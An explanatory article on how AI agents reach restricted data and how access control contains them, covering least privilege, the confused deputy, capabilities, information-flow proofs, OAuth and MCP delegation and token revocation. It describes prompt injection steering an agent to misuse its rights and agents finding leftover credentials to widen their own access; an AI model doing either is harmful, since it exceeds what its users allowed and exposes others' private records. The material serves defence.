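# AI agents and restricted data: how access control works, how it fails and how it is secured

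## What stands between an AI agent and restricted data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that agents act with limited human supervision. Many agents work with restricted data, meaning data that its owner shows only to some people: payroll tables, patient files, private mail, articles for subscribers. Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read or change such data.

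Private data is harder to protect with an agent than with a chatbot. When a chatbot only answered questions, a filter on its final answer could catch private data before it was disclosed. An agent also writes database queries, reads the rows that come back, passes data to other tools and stores notes for later. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agents and privacy, points out that private information can leak at each of these points.

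An agent's remit is the access its user or operator meant it to have for a task, and its reach is what it can actually read. Most problems with agents and restricted data occur because the agent's reach is larger than its remit.

### A model has no access of its own

A language model takes in text and puts out text, and it has no connection to a database, a file or a website. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request that names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. That software is usually the customer's own application, but some tools run on Anthropic's servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same arrangement for the models it hosts.

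An agent's reach therefore depends on what surrounds the model. Four things limit it: the tools that the software offers, the network routes open to those tools, the credentials they carry, and the checks that the data's owner runs. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity or carries a right of access. Along any one route, a request has to get past all four. If $T$, $N$, $C$ and $P$ are the sets of records that the tools, the network, the credentials and the owner's checks each allow, the reach along that route is their overlap:

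$$R = T \cap N \cap C \cap P$$

An agent cannot use a database credential, however powerful, without a network route to the database. But most agents have several routes to data, and can reach whatever any one of them allows. The University of Vermont gives its staff the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can access the same file through its built-in file tools or through the command line. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other, so if the rule on the file tools is strict but the rule on the command line is lax, the agent can still reach the file.

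An operator can give the agent a written instruction not to open salary records. The model will then request them less often, but the instruction does not block any requests the model still makes. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and written instructions influence what the model tries but not what the program allows. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a boundary as a limit that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

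Some controls are stronger than an instruction but weaker than a barrier. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person clicks "allow", but it protects data only if the person reads the request first. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that users who are asked too often learn to approve by reflex. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that blocks commands by matching their text is not a security boundary around the programs those commands start. For limits that have to hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts access to files and network connections.

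### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a personnel clerk asks an agent how many days of leave an employee has left. Several enforcement points lie between the question and the answer. At each one, software checks a request and can refuse it. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* separates the enforcement point from the policy engine, which decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. In small systems, one program often does both jobs.

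1. The agent program sends the question to the model together with a list of tools. The model replies with a request to look up the employee's leave balance in the personnel database. Nothing has left the agent program yet, and the program can apply rules of its own. Claude Code, for instance, goes through its "deny" rules, then its "ask" rules, then its "allow" rules, and the first match settles the matter.

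2. The program tries to connect to the database server and meets the network rule. A firewall, which permits or blocks connections between machines, lets the connection through or drops it. It typically works with addresses and has no idea which employee the clerk asked about. Network isolation is the strict form of this control, in which a program can contact only a few named machines or none.

3. The database service asks for a login, to establish who is making the request. On the public web a login page or a paywall stands at this point, and a paywall also checks for a subscription.

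4. After a login, services commonly issue a token, a string of characters that stands in for the login on later requests. The token check confirms that the token is genuine and has not expired. It also compares the request with the token's scope, the limits written into it, such as "read leave balances only".

5. The database checks the permission on the record itself. It may refuse the query, or it may silently leave out the rows that this requester may not see, which is called row-level security.

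6. The agent program passes the record to the model as text, and the model writes the clerk an answer.

Once the record is in the model's working text, the database's access checks no longer apply to it. Emailing the leave balance to someone is a new request at a new boundary. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) insist on a separate decision at each boundary, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to others.

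### Knowing who asks and deciding what they may do

Authentication, such as a login, establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, such as the permission on a record, decides whether that requester may do what it asks. Because these are separate checks, a system can get one right and the other wrong.

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but reduces the permission to "may send mail" in the credential it issues to the assistant. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver the same summary to Bob. Authentication works correctly, but the credential omits the policy's limits on content and recipient, so further checks of the credential cannot recover them.

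Many services issue API keys, fixed strings that give other programs access to the service. As NIST notes, such a key does not prove identity, and any person or program that holds it can use it. The service can check that the key is valid, but not whether an agent, an employee or a thief is presenting it.

Authorization can also become outdated during a task. A user may withdraw a permission, or another agent may use up an allowance that the two share. If the software checks rights only when the agent starts, an earlier approval stays in force after the reason for it has gone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of this problem and recommends verifying identity and authorization again for each request.

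### A personnel database with 10,000 records

Suppose the clerk's database holds 10,000 records, and she is allowed to see only the 200 that belong to her own department. The agent's task requires one of those 200. The operator can connect the agent to the database in three ways.

Suppose a clerk uses an AI agent to look up a record in a restricted database. The quickest way to give the agent access is through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and often has broad rights. In this example, the account can read everything in the database. Under delegated access, the agent acts with some or all of the clerk's rights, and the database treats its queries as hers. The narrowest arrangement is a grant for one record that expires when the task is done. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task needs.

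| How the agent connects | Records within reach | Of these, closed to the clerk | Of these, not needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,999 |
| Clerk's delegated access | 200 | 0 | 199 |
| Grant for one record | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The database accepts any read query from the service account because the login succeeds, the token is valid, and the account may read every row. If the clerk asks about someone in another department, or the model confuses two names, the database returns the record. The other 9,800 records are protected only by the model's training and instructions, which it may not follow every time. An operator can put a filter between the agent and the database that looks up the clerk's rights before each query. Protection then depends on the filter, since the database will still return any row.

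In a successful run under any of the three arrangements, the agent makes one query, retrieves one record and answers correctly, so excess access is easy to miss. Zhou and Zhang observe that a normal run can leave excessive rights unused, and they want evaluations to examine the unauthorized actions that remain possible as well as what the agent did. Simpler software can have the same fault. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that had access to everyone's meetings but needed only those of the user making the request.

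An agent can't always be limited to a single record, because somebody has to know which record it needs before it starts. If two employees share a name, the agent must search before it can pick, and a grant for one record does not cover the search. Booth and colleagues pose the more general open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One answer, from Zhou and Zhang, is to authorize access in stages. The agent might first get a list of names and departments, without pay or leave data, and then ask for the one record it has identified. This adds a step and perhaps an approval. Broad access takes no extra work at installation, which probably explains much of its appeal. Lahjouji and Colaco find that agents often hold wider permissions than any single task requires.

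### Four ways beyond the remit

An agent can end up reading what it should not in four ways:

1. Someone gave it too much access.
2. It found a credential.
3. Injected text misled it.
4. A barrier was missing or faulty.

When an agent has too much access, the checks work as the administrator set them up, but the settings are wrong. The service account in the personnel department is a clear example. Another of the Australian directorate's examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Ordinary users also give agents too much access. NIST describes people sharing their passwords with agents, or running agents under their own accounts on their own computers. The agent can then do whatever its user can, and a service may struggle to tell the two apart. An administrator can find excess access in advance by comparing the account's rights with the task.

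A found credential is harder to foresee. Suppose the operator correctly connected the agent through the clerk's delegated access, but a settings file on a shared drive contains the service account's key. If the agent reads the file and uses the key, it can reach 10,000 records instead of 200, without any attacker being involved. The login and the permission check will accept the key because it is genuine. NIST reports that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also warns that agents, which try many paths to a goal, may find credentials that nobody maintains any more and use them to widen their own rights. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, because a key may no longer work by the time an agent finds it.

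Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives the clerk's question and the documents it reads as one body of text, so it can mistake part of a document for a request from the clerk. If a letter in an employee's file contains such text, the agent might fetch other records or send them elsewhere. The injected text by itself gives the agent no new rights, but it can make the agent use its existing rights for someone else's purpose, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The number of records at risk therefore depends on how the operator connected the agent: up to 10,000 with the service account, 200 with the clerk's access, and one with the single grant.

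Even carefully granted permissions can fail to protect data if a barrier is missing or faulty. For example, a database may enforce its permissions perfectly while a nightly export of the same table sits in an unrestricted folder. As Lahjouji and Colaco note, files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read the full contents of any file it can open. Checks that run only at startup and outdated lists of permitted resources also leave gaps. An agent can go through these gaps during ordinary work without the agent or its user noticing.

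Real cases may combine several of these. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organization's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the agent's rights and can change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions appear to be the trusted agent's own. Narrower rights for the agent would greatly limit what the attacker could do, though they would not prevent the takeover of the tool.

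## What access-control theory says about agents

The advice to give an agent only the rights its task needs is about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included this rule, called least privilege, among eight principles for protecting stored data. The paper's main argument was that least privilege limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies to an agent that confuses two names as much as to one that an attacker controls.

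Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They therefore distrusted programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

An administrator can follow both principles and still not know whether her system is secure. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this is hard to prove because it requires having anticipated every threat.

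### Whether a right can spread

Suppose an administrator wants to know whether an agent could ever read the payroll table. If permissions never change, she can look the answer up. But some agents can share folders, create accounts or connect new tools, and each of these actions may change who can read what, so checking current access is not enough. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a user called O'Hara who has no access to file X may be able to change the list of people who do, or to change who may change that list, and so on.

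*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines safety in access control mathematically. Its model is a table called the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. The cell $P[s,o]$ lists the rights that $s$ has over $o$. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command puts it into a cell that did not hold it before. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many such leaks are harmless, since people use these systems to share things. A useful safety test therefore removes the trusted users from the table and checks whether the others could still spread the right.

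Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every starting table, whether a right can leak. They showed that a table of rights can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rows of the table stand for cells of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state, and commands reproduce its moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

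An administrator can still prove that one particular agent's permissions are safe, and some kinds of system have a general method for deciding safety. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they thought such systems too limited to be realistic. Safety is also decidable if nobody can create new users or objects, but the computation may be impractically slow. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year for which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

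The practical lesson is to restrict agents' power to change permissions. If an agent can read and edit records but cannot share them, create accounts or grant roles, it cannot widen its own rights through the permission system. The administrator then has much less to check when working out what the agent could access.

### Hardy's compiler

Even an agent with carefully chosen rights may use the wrong ones for a particular request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run.

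1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff then changed the compiler so that it also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote them to a file in the system directory, so the staff gave it the right to write files there.
3. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users had no right to change it.
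4. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw that the compiler had the right to write in that directory and opened the file.
6. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

Every component worked as its programmers intended. The compiler had rights from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but no way to specify which rights to use. Hardy called the problem "the confused deputy" because the compiler was acting for two parties.

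The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not refuse all files outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on the system directory would have blocked users with legitimate access to it, and a ban on the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added an operation that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

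*Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, attributes the confused deputy problem to "too much ambient authority". Ambient authority is the rights a program has because of where it runs or which account it runs under. The system applies these rights to any request the program makes. An agent with a service account is in the same position as the compiler. The administrator supplied the account, the clerk supplies the employee's name, and the database checks only the account.

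Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. A capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, which Tymshare's system handled separately. The staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have named it as the destination.

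In the personnel department, the clerk's software could pass the agent her question and references to the 200 records she is allowed to see. A request about anyone else would fail because neither she nor the agent would have a reference to that person's record. This works as long as the agent has no broader capability of its own. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that would always use one reference for statistics and another for debugging, but a language model selects which reference to use as it works, and the text it reads can affect that selection. If the operator also gives the agent a capability for the whole table, perhaps for a monthly report, a malicious letter could cause the agent to use that capability while helping the clerk.

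Capabilities are also hard to take back. Saltzer and Schroeder describe Doe, who lets Smith read a file and then remembers that it contains something confidential. In a simple capability system, Smith may have stored copies of the capability anywhere or passed them to others, and Doe's only remedy is to destroy the file. One fix is to make each capability point to an intermediate object that Doe can delete. Another is an access control list, a list of authorized users attached to the file, which the system checks at each use. Saltzer and Schroeder favored combining the two, using lists as the lasting record of who may do what and capabilities as a fast, short-lived mechanism underneath.

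### Two permitted accesses and one forbidden flow

Capabilities solve the confused deputy problem, but they do not control what a program does with data it has already read. Suppose an agent holds only two capabilities, one to read an employee's medical certificate and one to write to the department's shared calendar, and needs both to record an absence. If it copies the diagnosis into the calendar entry, every access check succeeds because the agent was allowed to read the certificate and change the calendar, but the whole department can now see the diagnosis.

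Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty for a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Lampson wanted to confine the program so that it could pass information only to the customer. He noted that incorrect results at least leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data. It could save the data in a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services, which is a legitimate channel. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the signal from the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

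Banning a confined program from calling any other program would stop these leaks, provided the confined program also keeps no memory between calls. Lampson thought the ban impractical and proposed a weaker rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. This is demanding for agents. An agent that sends a certificate to an outside translation service has to trust the service or confine it. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next breaks the no-memory condition.

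Labels offer a more flexible approach. Saltzer and Schroeder consider a company that keeps its pricing policy and its new product line in separate compartments, and a borrowed program that may use both. If $L$ is the set of compartments attached to a program or a file, the program may read a file when

$$L(\text{file}) \subseteq L(\text{program})$$

but may write to it only when

$$L(\text{file}) = L(\text{program}).$$

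The stricter rule for writing stops the program from copying secrets about the new product into a file marked only "pricing policy". Likewise, an agent working in the "medical" compartment could not write to an unmarked calendar.

That also blocks the harmless entry "absent until Friday", which the department needs. Someone has to decide that this part of the certificate may leave the compartment, which is called declassification. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a person to make that decision, and considered how to involve people systematically an open research topic.

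### Noninterference

Information-flow control extends such labels from files to individual values inside a program. Its central guarantee is noninterference, which means that protected inputs cannot change what an outsider observes. If an agent reads a salary and then writes to a supplier, the supplier must see the same thing whether the salary is 40,000 or 90,000. The agent therefore cannot quote the salary. It also cannot write only when the salary is above 60,000, because the supplier could then learn something about the salary from whether a message arrives.

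Write $x \sim_n y$ when two situations look identical to an observer who may see data up to level $n$. For a program $F$ that always gives the same output for the same input, noninterference is

$$x \sim_n y \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \sim_n F(y).$$

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so for an agent we have to compare the probabilities of its possible outputs.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a guarantee of this kind for a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and results computed from it inherit the label. The conversation with the model also inherits labels, so once a secret enters it, the model's later answers count as secret. A programmer can keep the "secret" label off the main conversation by handling the secret in a separate one.

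The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write code and run it. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They also used Lean to write the software that runs the agents, so their theorems apply to the working program as well as to a description of it.

The guarantee has one deliberate gap: a secret may affect whether the program finishes. A check might stop the program for one salary and not for another, for instance. Garby and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can reveal. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the probabilities that the program fails to finish for two different secrets, the statistical distance $\Delta$ between what an observer sees in the two cases satisfies

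$$\Delta \leq \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}.$$

Statistical distance is half the sum of the differences in each outcome's probability, so with failure rates of 2% and 4% those differences add up to at most six percentage points. Repeated runs can reveal more, and agents often retry after an error, so Garby and colleagues had their test agent practice on artificial data until its code worked before running the code on the real task.

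Useful agents also need exceptions. For example, an agent that sorts incoming mail has to act on something it read in an untrusted message, even if only the category. For such cases, the language has an explicit operation, endorsement, that marks untrusted data as trusted. If the program accepts only $n$ fixed categories, the sender can influence the result by at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or three bits for eight categories. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement cannot cause secrets to leak, though by design it lets untrusted text influence what the agent does.

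Garby and colleagues tested an agent built this way on simulated banking tasks, some of which contained injected instructions. Across three models, the attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Without attacks, the agent completed between 65% and 75% of the tasks. When they switched endorsement off for two of the models, completion fell from 75% to 63% for one and from 65% to 54% for the other. There were only 16 different tasks, so these percentages are uncertain by about 20 points either way. The security result is more certain, though it covers only one simulated bank. CaMeL and Fides also apply information-flow control to agents, with different rules about what to track.

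### Two conditions for an agent's permissions

Noninterference concerns data after the agent has read it. Zhou and Zhang state two further conditions, one for the agent's plan and one for the software that enforces the user's decision. The condition on plans is

$$A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where $\pi$ is a plan, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions it requires, and $G$ is the set the agent currently has. Zhou and Zhang illustrate it with an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records on the company's own machines. Or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service, which requires permission to disclose the data. If both plans produce a good enough report and $G$ contains no permission to disclose, only the local plan qualifies.

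This changes how least privilege applies to agents. An administrator who considers only the plan with the outside service may limit the agent to exactly the permissions that plan needs and still give it more access than the report requires. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions before asking for more.

A plan can meet this condition while the software allows far more than the user approved. The condition on enforcement is

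$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy and $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is every technical effect those controls allow. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from "message to address 17" to "message to Alice". $[\![P]\!]$ is everything the policy permits.

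Zhou and Zhang's mail example, in which permission to send summary $S$ to Alice becomes a general right to send mail, breaks this condition. Suppose the agent has three documents and five addresses. The policy allows one combination:

$$[\![P]\!] = \{(S, \text{Alice})\}.$$

The credential allows all $3 \times 5 = 15$ combinations of recipient and content, but the policy permits only one. The condition on controls therefore fails even if the agent sends only the right summary to Alice, because it concerns what the controls would allow. The agent's plan still meets the condition on plans. To repair the system, the mail service could check the recipient and the content, or another program could do so before the request reaches the service.

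A system that blocks all mail also satisfies the condition, so the condition measures safety but not usefulness. When the policy limits totals, the condition also has to cover the whole history of the task. For example, if a user permits one purchase and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one item, they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit.

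Zhou and Zhang explain that a computer can check the enforcement condition automatically when the policy and the tool descriptions use a suitably restricted logical language, $\alpha$ doesn't miss any effect, and the agent has no route around the controls. Restricting the language is the same kind of compromise that Harrison and colleagues recommended to operating system designers. They advised giving up on a method that works for every system and choosing a system that some method can handle.

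### What the proofs leave out

All these results take the policy as given. If an administrator grants access to 10,000 records when the task needs one, more plans satisfy $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, including plans that read records the task doesn't need. Similarly, noninterference protects a salary only if someone has labeled it secret.

The software may also differ from the model in the proof. In the banking test, Garby and colleagues wrote the tools in their own language, so the labels followed the data through them. A real mail service isn't written in that language, so the guarantee depends on an accurate description of what the service does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to another company while its name and inputs stay the same. The theorem also leaves out Lampson's covert channels, because it assumes an observer who sees the program's results but not how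 long the program ran or how heavily it loaded the machine.

Published proofs can also contain mistakes. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its analysis of systems where each command makes a single change. A checker such as Lean can catch faulty steps in a proof, but it cannot verify that the theorem describes the system a company runs.

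Formal labels can also fail to reflect what a piece of data means for a decision. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that checks with a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is a single bit, so the bit-counting argument for endorsement implies that an attacker has almost no influence. Yet a false "yes" could release the whole draft. The software can restrict the answer's form and record its source, but the company still has to specify who may approve the release.

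## How agents are given credentials, and what the standards guarantee

An agent's request to the personnel database has to carry a credential, which operators mostly supply in one of five ways. They can paste an API key into a configuration file, or log the agent in through a service account that several programs share. They can let the agent act with part of a user's rights through OAuth, the standard used when people allow an app to see their calendar. They can also give the agent its own identity, or leave the credential with a broker, a separate program that makes the call and returns only the result.

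| Arrangement | Who can misuse it | How long it lasts | How to end it | What the service's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a configuration file | Any person or program that can read the file | Usually until someone replaces it | Replace the key in every program that uses it | The key, not who used it |
| Shared service account | Every program and person with the login | Until someone changes the login | Change the login everywhere | The account, not which agent |
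| Delegated access through OAuth | The agent, or a thief with the token | Often minutes or hours, longer if the agent can renew it | Withdraw the grant; tokens already issued may work until they expire | The user, and the agent if the token names it |
| Agent's own identity | That agent, or a thief with its keys | As long as the agent is in service, though its tokens can be short-lived | Disable that one identity | The agent, and the user only if the token names one |
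| Broker | An agent that requests the wrong call, or a thief who breaks into the broker | The stored credential may last years; an approval can cover one call | Refuse the agent's requests at the broker | The broker's account; the broker's own log can show which agent asked |

Pasted keys and shared logins are quick to set up, but they make misuse hard to trace and stop. If six agents share a login and one starts opening files it has no reason to read, the log shows only the shared account. The administrator can't tell which agent it was, and changing the login interrupts all six. Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents erase accountability and make revocation "slow and incomplete."

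*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual practice "authorization by exposure", because the agent can act only if a reusable secret sits inside its program. If injected text misleads an agent for a few minutes and the secret leaks, the attacker can keep using it after the session ends. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, that found exploitable credential leaks in 520.

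### An OAuth delegation, step by step

OAuth replaces the pasted key with a token that a user approves and that expires. Many agents follow the version of the procedure in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. Three programs take part: the agent program, the server in front of the data, and an authorization server, often the company's login system, which issues the tokens. In the personnel department, the delegation would go like this:

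1. The agent program asks the leave server for a balance without a token. The server refuses. Its reply leads the program to the right authorization server and should also name the scope the request needs, such as "read leave balances".

2. The program identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by a web address at which its maker publishes its details.

3. The program opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scope and identifies the leave server as the place where the token will be used. It also includes a fingerprint of a new secret that the program keeps to itself.

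4. The clerk logs in and consents. The authorization server sends a short-lived code back through her browser, and the program checks that any issuer named in the reply is the server it chose.

5. The program trades the code for an access token, presenting the secret from step 3. Someone who intercepted only the code could not make this trade.

6. The program attaches the token to every request. Besides the usual checks on the token, the leave server confirms that the authorization server issued it for this server.

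7. When the access token expires, the program may be able to get a new one with a refresh token, a second credential that spares the clerk another login.

The model need not see any of these secrets, since the surrounding program can handle them.

The check on the token's destination, called audience restriction, stops an attacker from using a token stolen from one server to get into another. Suppose the same agent also uses a calendar server that an attacker has taken over. Without the restriction, the attacker could take the token that the agent sends to the calendar server, present it to the leave server and read records as the clerk. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires each server to reject tokens issued for another and forbids it to pass the agent's token on. If the leave server needs data from payroll, it has to get a separate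 token, which prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. The restriction works only if the authorization server writes the intended audience into the token.

An agent can gain scopes during a session. If the clerk next asks the agent to correct a balance, the leave server refuses and returns the name of the missing scope, and the program requests a new token. Under MCP, the program should include its earlier scopes in that request so that it keeps permissions it still needs. An agent that works through many different tasks will therefore accumulate permissions unless somebody deliberately requests fewer.

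### Which rules are in force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, publishes its finished specifications as numbered documents called RFCs. Its drafts can change or lapse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) belongs to a separate project and has its own dated revisions. It gained OAuth-based authorization in March 2025, and its June 2025 revision already required clients to name the server a token is for. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, replaced one from November 2025.

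| Specification | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (RFC 6749) | The basic delegation procedure | Published |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Trading one token for another, for example a narrower one | Published |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Naming the service a token is for | Published |
| Protected resource metadata (RFC 9728) | Letting a service advertise its authorization server | Published |
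| OAuth 2.1 | A consolidated, stricter set of OAuth rules | IETF draft |
| Client ID metadata documents | Identifying a program by a web address | IETF draft |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | The procedure described above | In force, but optional |

A company can therefore comply fully with MCP while relying on two documents that the IETF has not finished. MCP also now discourages dynamic client registration, in which a program signs itself up with an authorization server on the spot, even though a published RFC defines it. MCP keeps it only for older systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, explains that open registration of this kind produces large numbers of anonymous programs that nobody can trace to a developer or a company.

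No finished IETF standard deals specifically with agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and, by design, defines no new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the text and continues to work on it under another name, but it is still a draft.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a buyer can't infer much about a product's security from its support for MCP. A server that runs on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings, so the standard still allows pasted keys. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. The scan predates the current revision of MCP, so the proportion may have fallen, but publishing a rule for an optional feature doesn't add that feature to servers already running.

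Even a server that follows every rule will usually accept a stolen token, because ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. MCP recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them. A stronger arrangement ties the token to a private key, so that each request needs fresh proof that the sender has the key. South notes that the OpenID Foundation's FAPI rules for bank transfers and other high-risk uses already require such tokens. Tying a token to a key protects against theft but not against a misled agent, because the agent has the right key.

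### When work passes to a second agent

Suppose the clerk's agent asks a second agent, which has the leave rules, to calculate a leave entitlement. If the first agent shares its own token, the second gets all the same rights, and nobody can tell from the log which agent acted.

With token exchange, the first agent presents the clerk's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which issues a new token that can have fewer scopes and an earlier expiry. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such a token typically has one field for the user and another for the agent acting for her, so the leave server can identify both. Prakash objects that exchange leaves no record of the original chain of approvals. The field for the acting agent can provide that record, but only if the authorization server fills it in at each handover and the receiving service reads it.

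The authorization server has to take part in every exchange. South considers this a good fit inside one organization, where it keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, though it adds some delay. It works less well when the second agent belongs to another company with its own authorization server.

Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. The issuer has a secret key $k$ and computes a keyed checksum of the grant $m$:

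$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, m).$$

The first agent can add a condition $c_1$, such as "only this employee's record", and compute a new checksum that uses the old one as its key:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1).$$

The first agent then passes on $m$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The second agent can add further conditions in the same way. It would need $s_0$ to remove $c_1$, and it cannot work out $s_0$ from $s_1$. The service knows $k$, so it can recompute the whole sequence and then test each condition.

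But any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, and could use it to forge new ones. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the private key's holder can make. Prakash's AIP is built on Biscuit. The first block of an AIP token sets the rights, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the work on adds a signed block, and a block that would widen the rights fails the check. In a test with several cooperating agents, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total running time. It also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried. AIP would still accept a misled agent's request if the token allowed it.

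*AGENTCAP* (2026), another proposal, writes the narrowing rule as a set of inequalities. A token for a second agent must keep the same action and resource, and must satisfy

$$b' \leq b, \qquad e' \leq e, \qquad d' < d,$$

where $b$ is the number of calls allowed, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further handovers allowed. The marked letters belong to the new token. Because $d$ falls at every step, the chain has to end. The inequalities compare one new token with its parent, though, so several helpers could together exceed the limit, like the two agents that each bought one item. To prevent this, the program that checks the tokens has to charge all the helpers' calls to a single account.

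### Taking access back

South describes revocation as "largely unsolved" once agents pass rights to one another. In ordinary OAuth, the clerk can withdraw her consent, which stops the agent from renewing its token. But a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will still accept the current token until it expires. Revocation is harder with macaroons and similar tokens because the issuer may not know who has received a narrowed copy.

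Short token expiry times help less with agents than with people, because an agent that makes ten calls a second can make 36,000 before a one-hour token expires. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead. With a limit of five, an agent can make at most five calls even if its token is revoked late.

Another remedy is to tell services about the withdrawal. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a login system send security events to connected services almost immediately. *AGENTCAP* instead sends each request through a gateway that looks up whether the token is still valid. The withdrawal then takes effect at once, but this gives up part of the advantage of tokens that a service can check by itself.

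Revocation must also preserve legitimate access. If two clerks have each delegated work to the same agent and one of them leaves, the agent should lose the rights that clerk delegated but keep the other's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that treats delegations as links in a graph. Removing a link cuts off an agent only if no other valid path leads to it.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

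A broker avoids much of this trouble because the agent never has a reusable credential to lose. It also suits older services that accept only a fixed key. The agent presents a modern token to the broker, which swaps it for that key.

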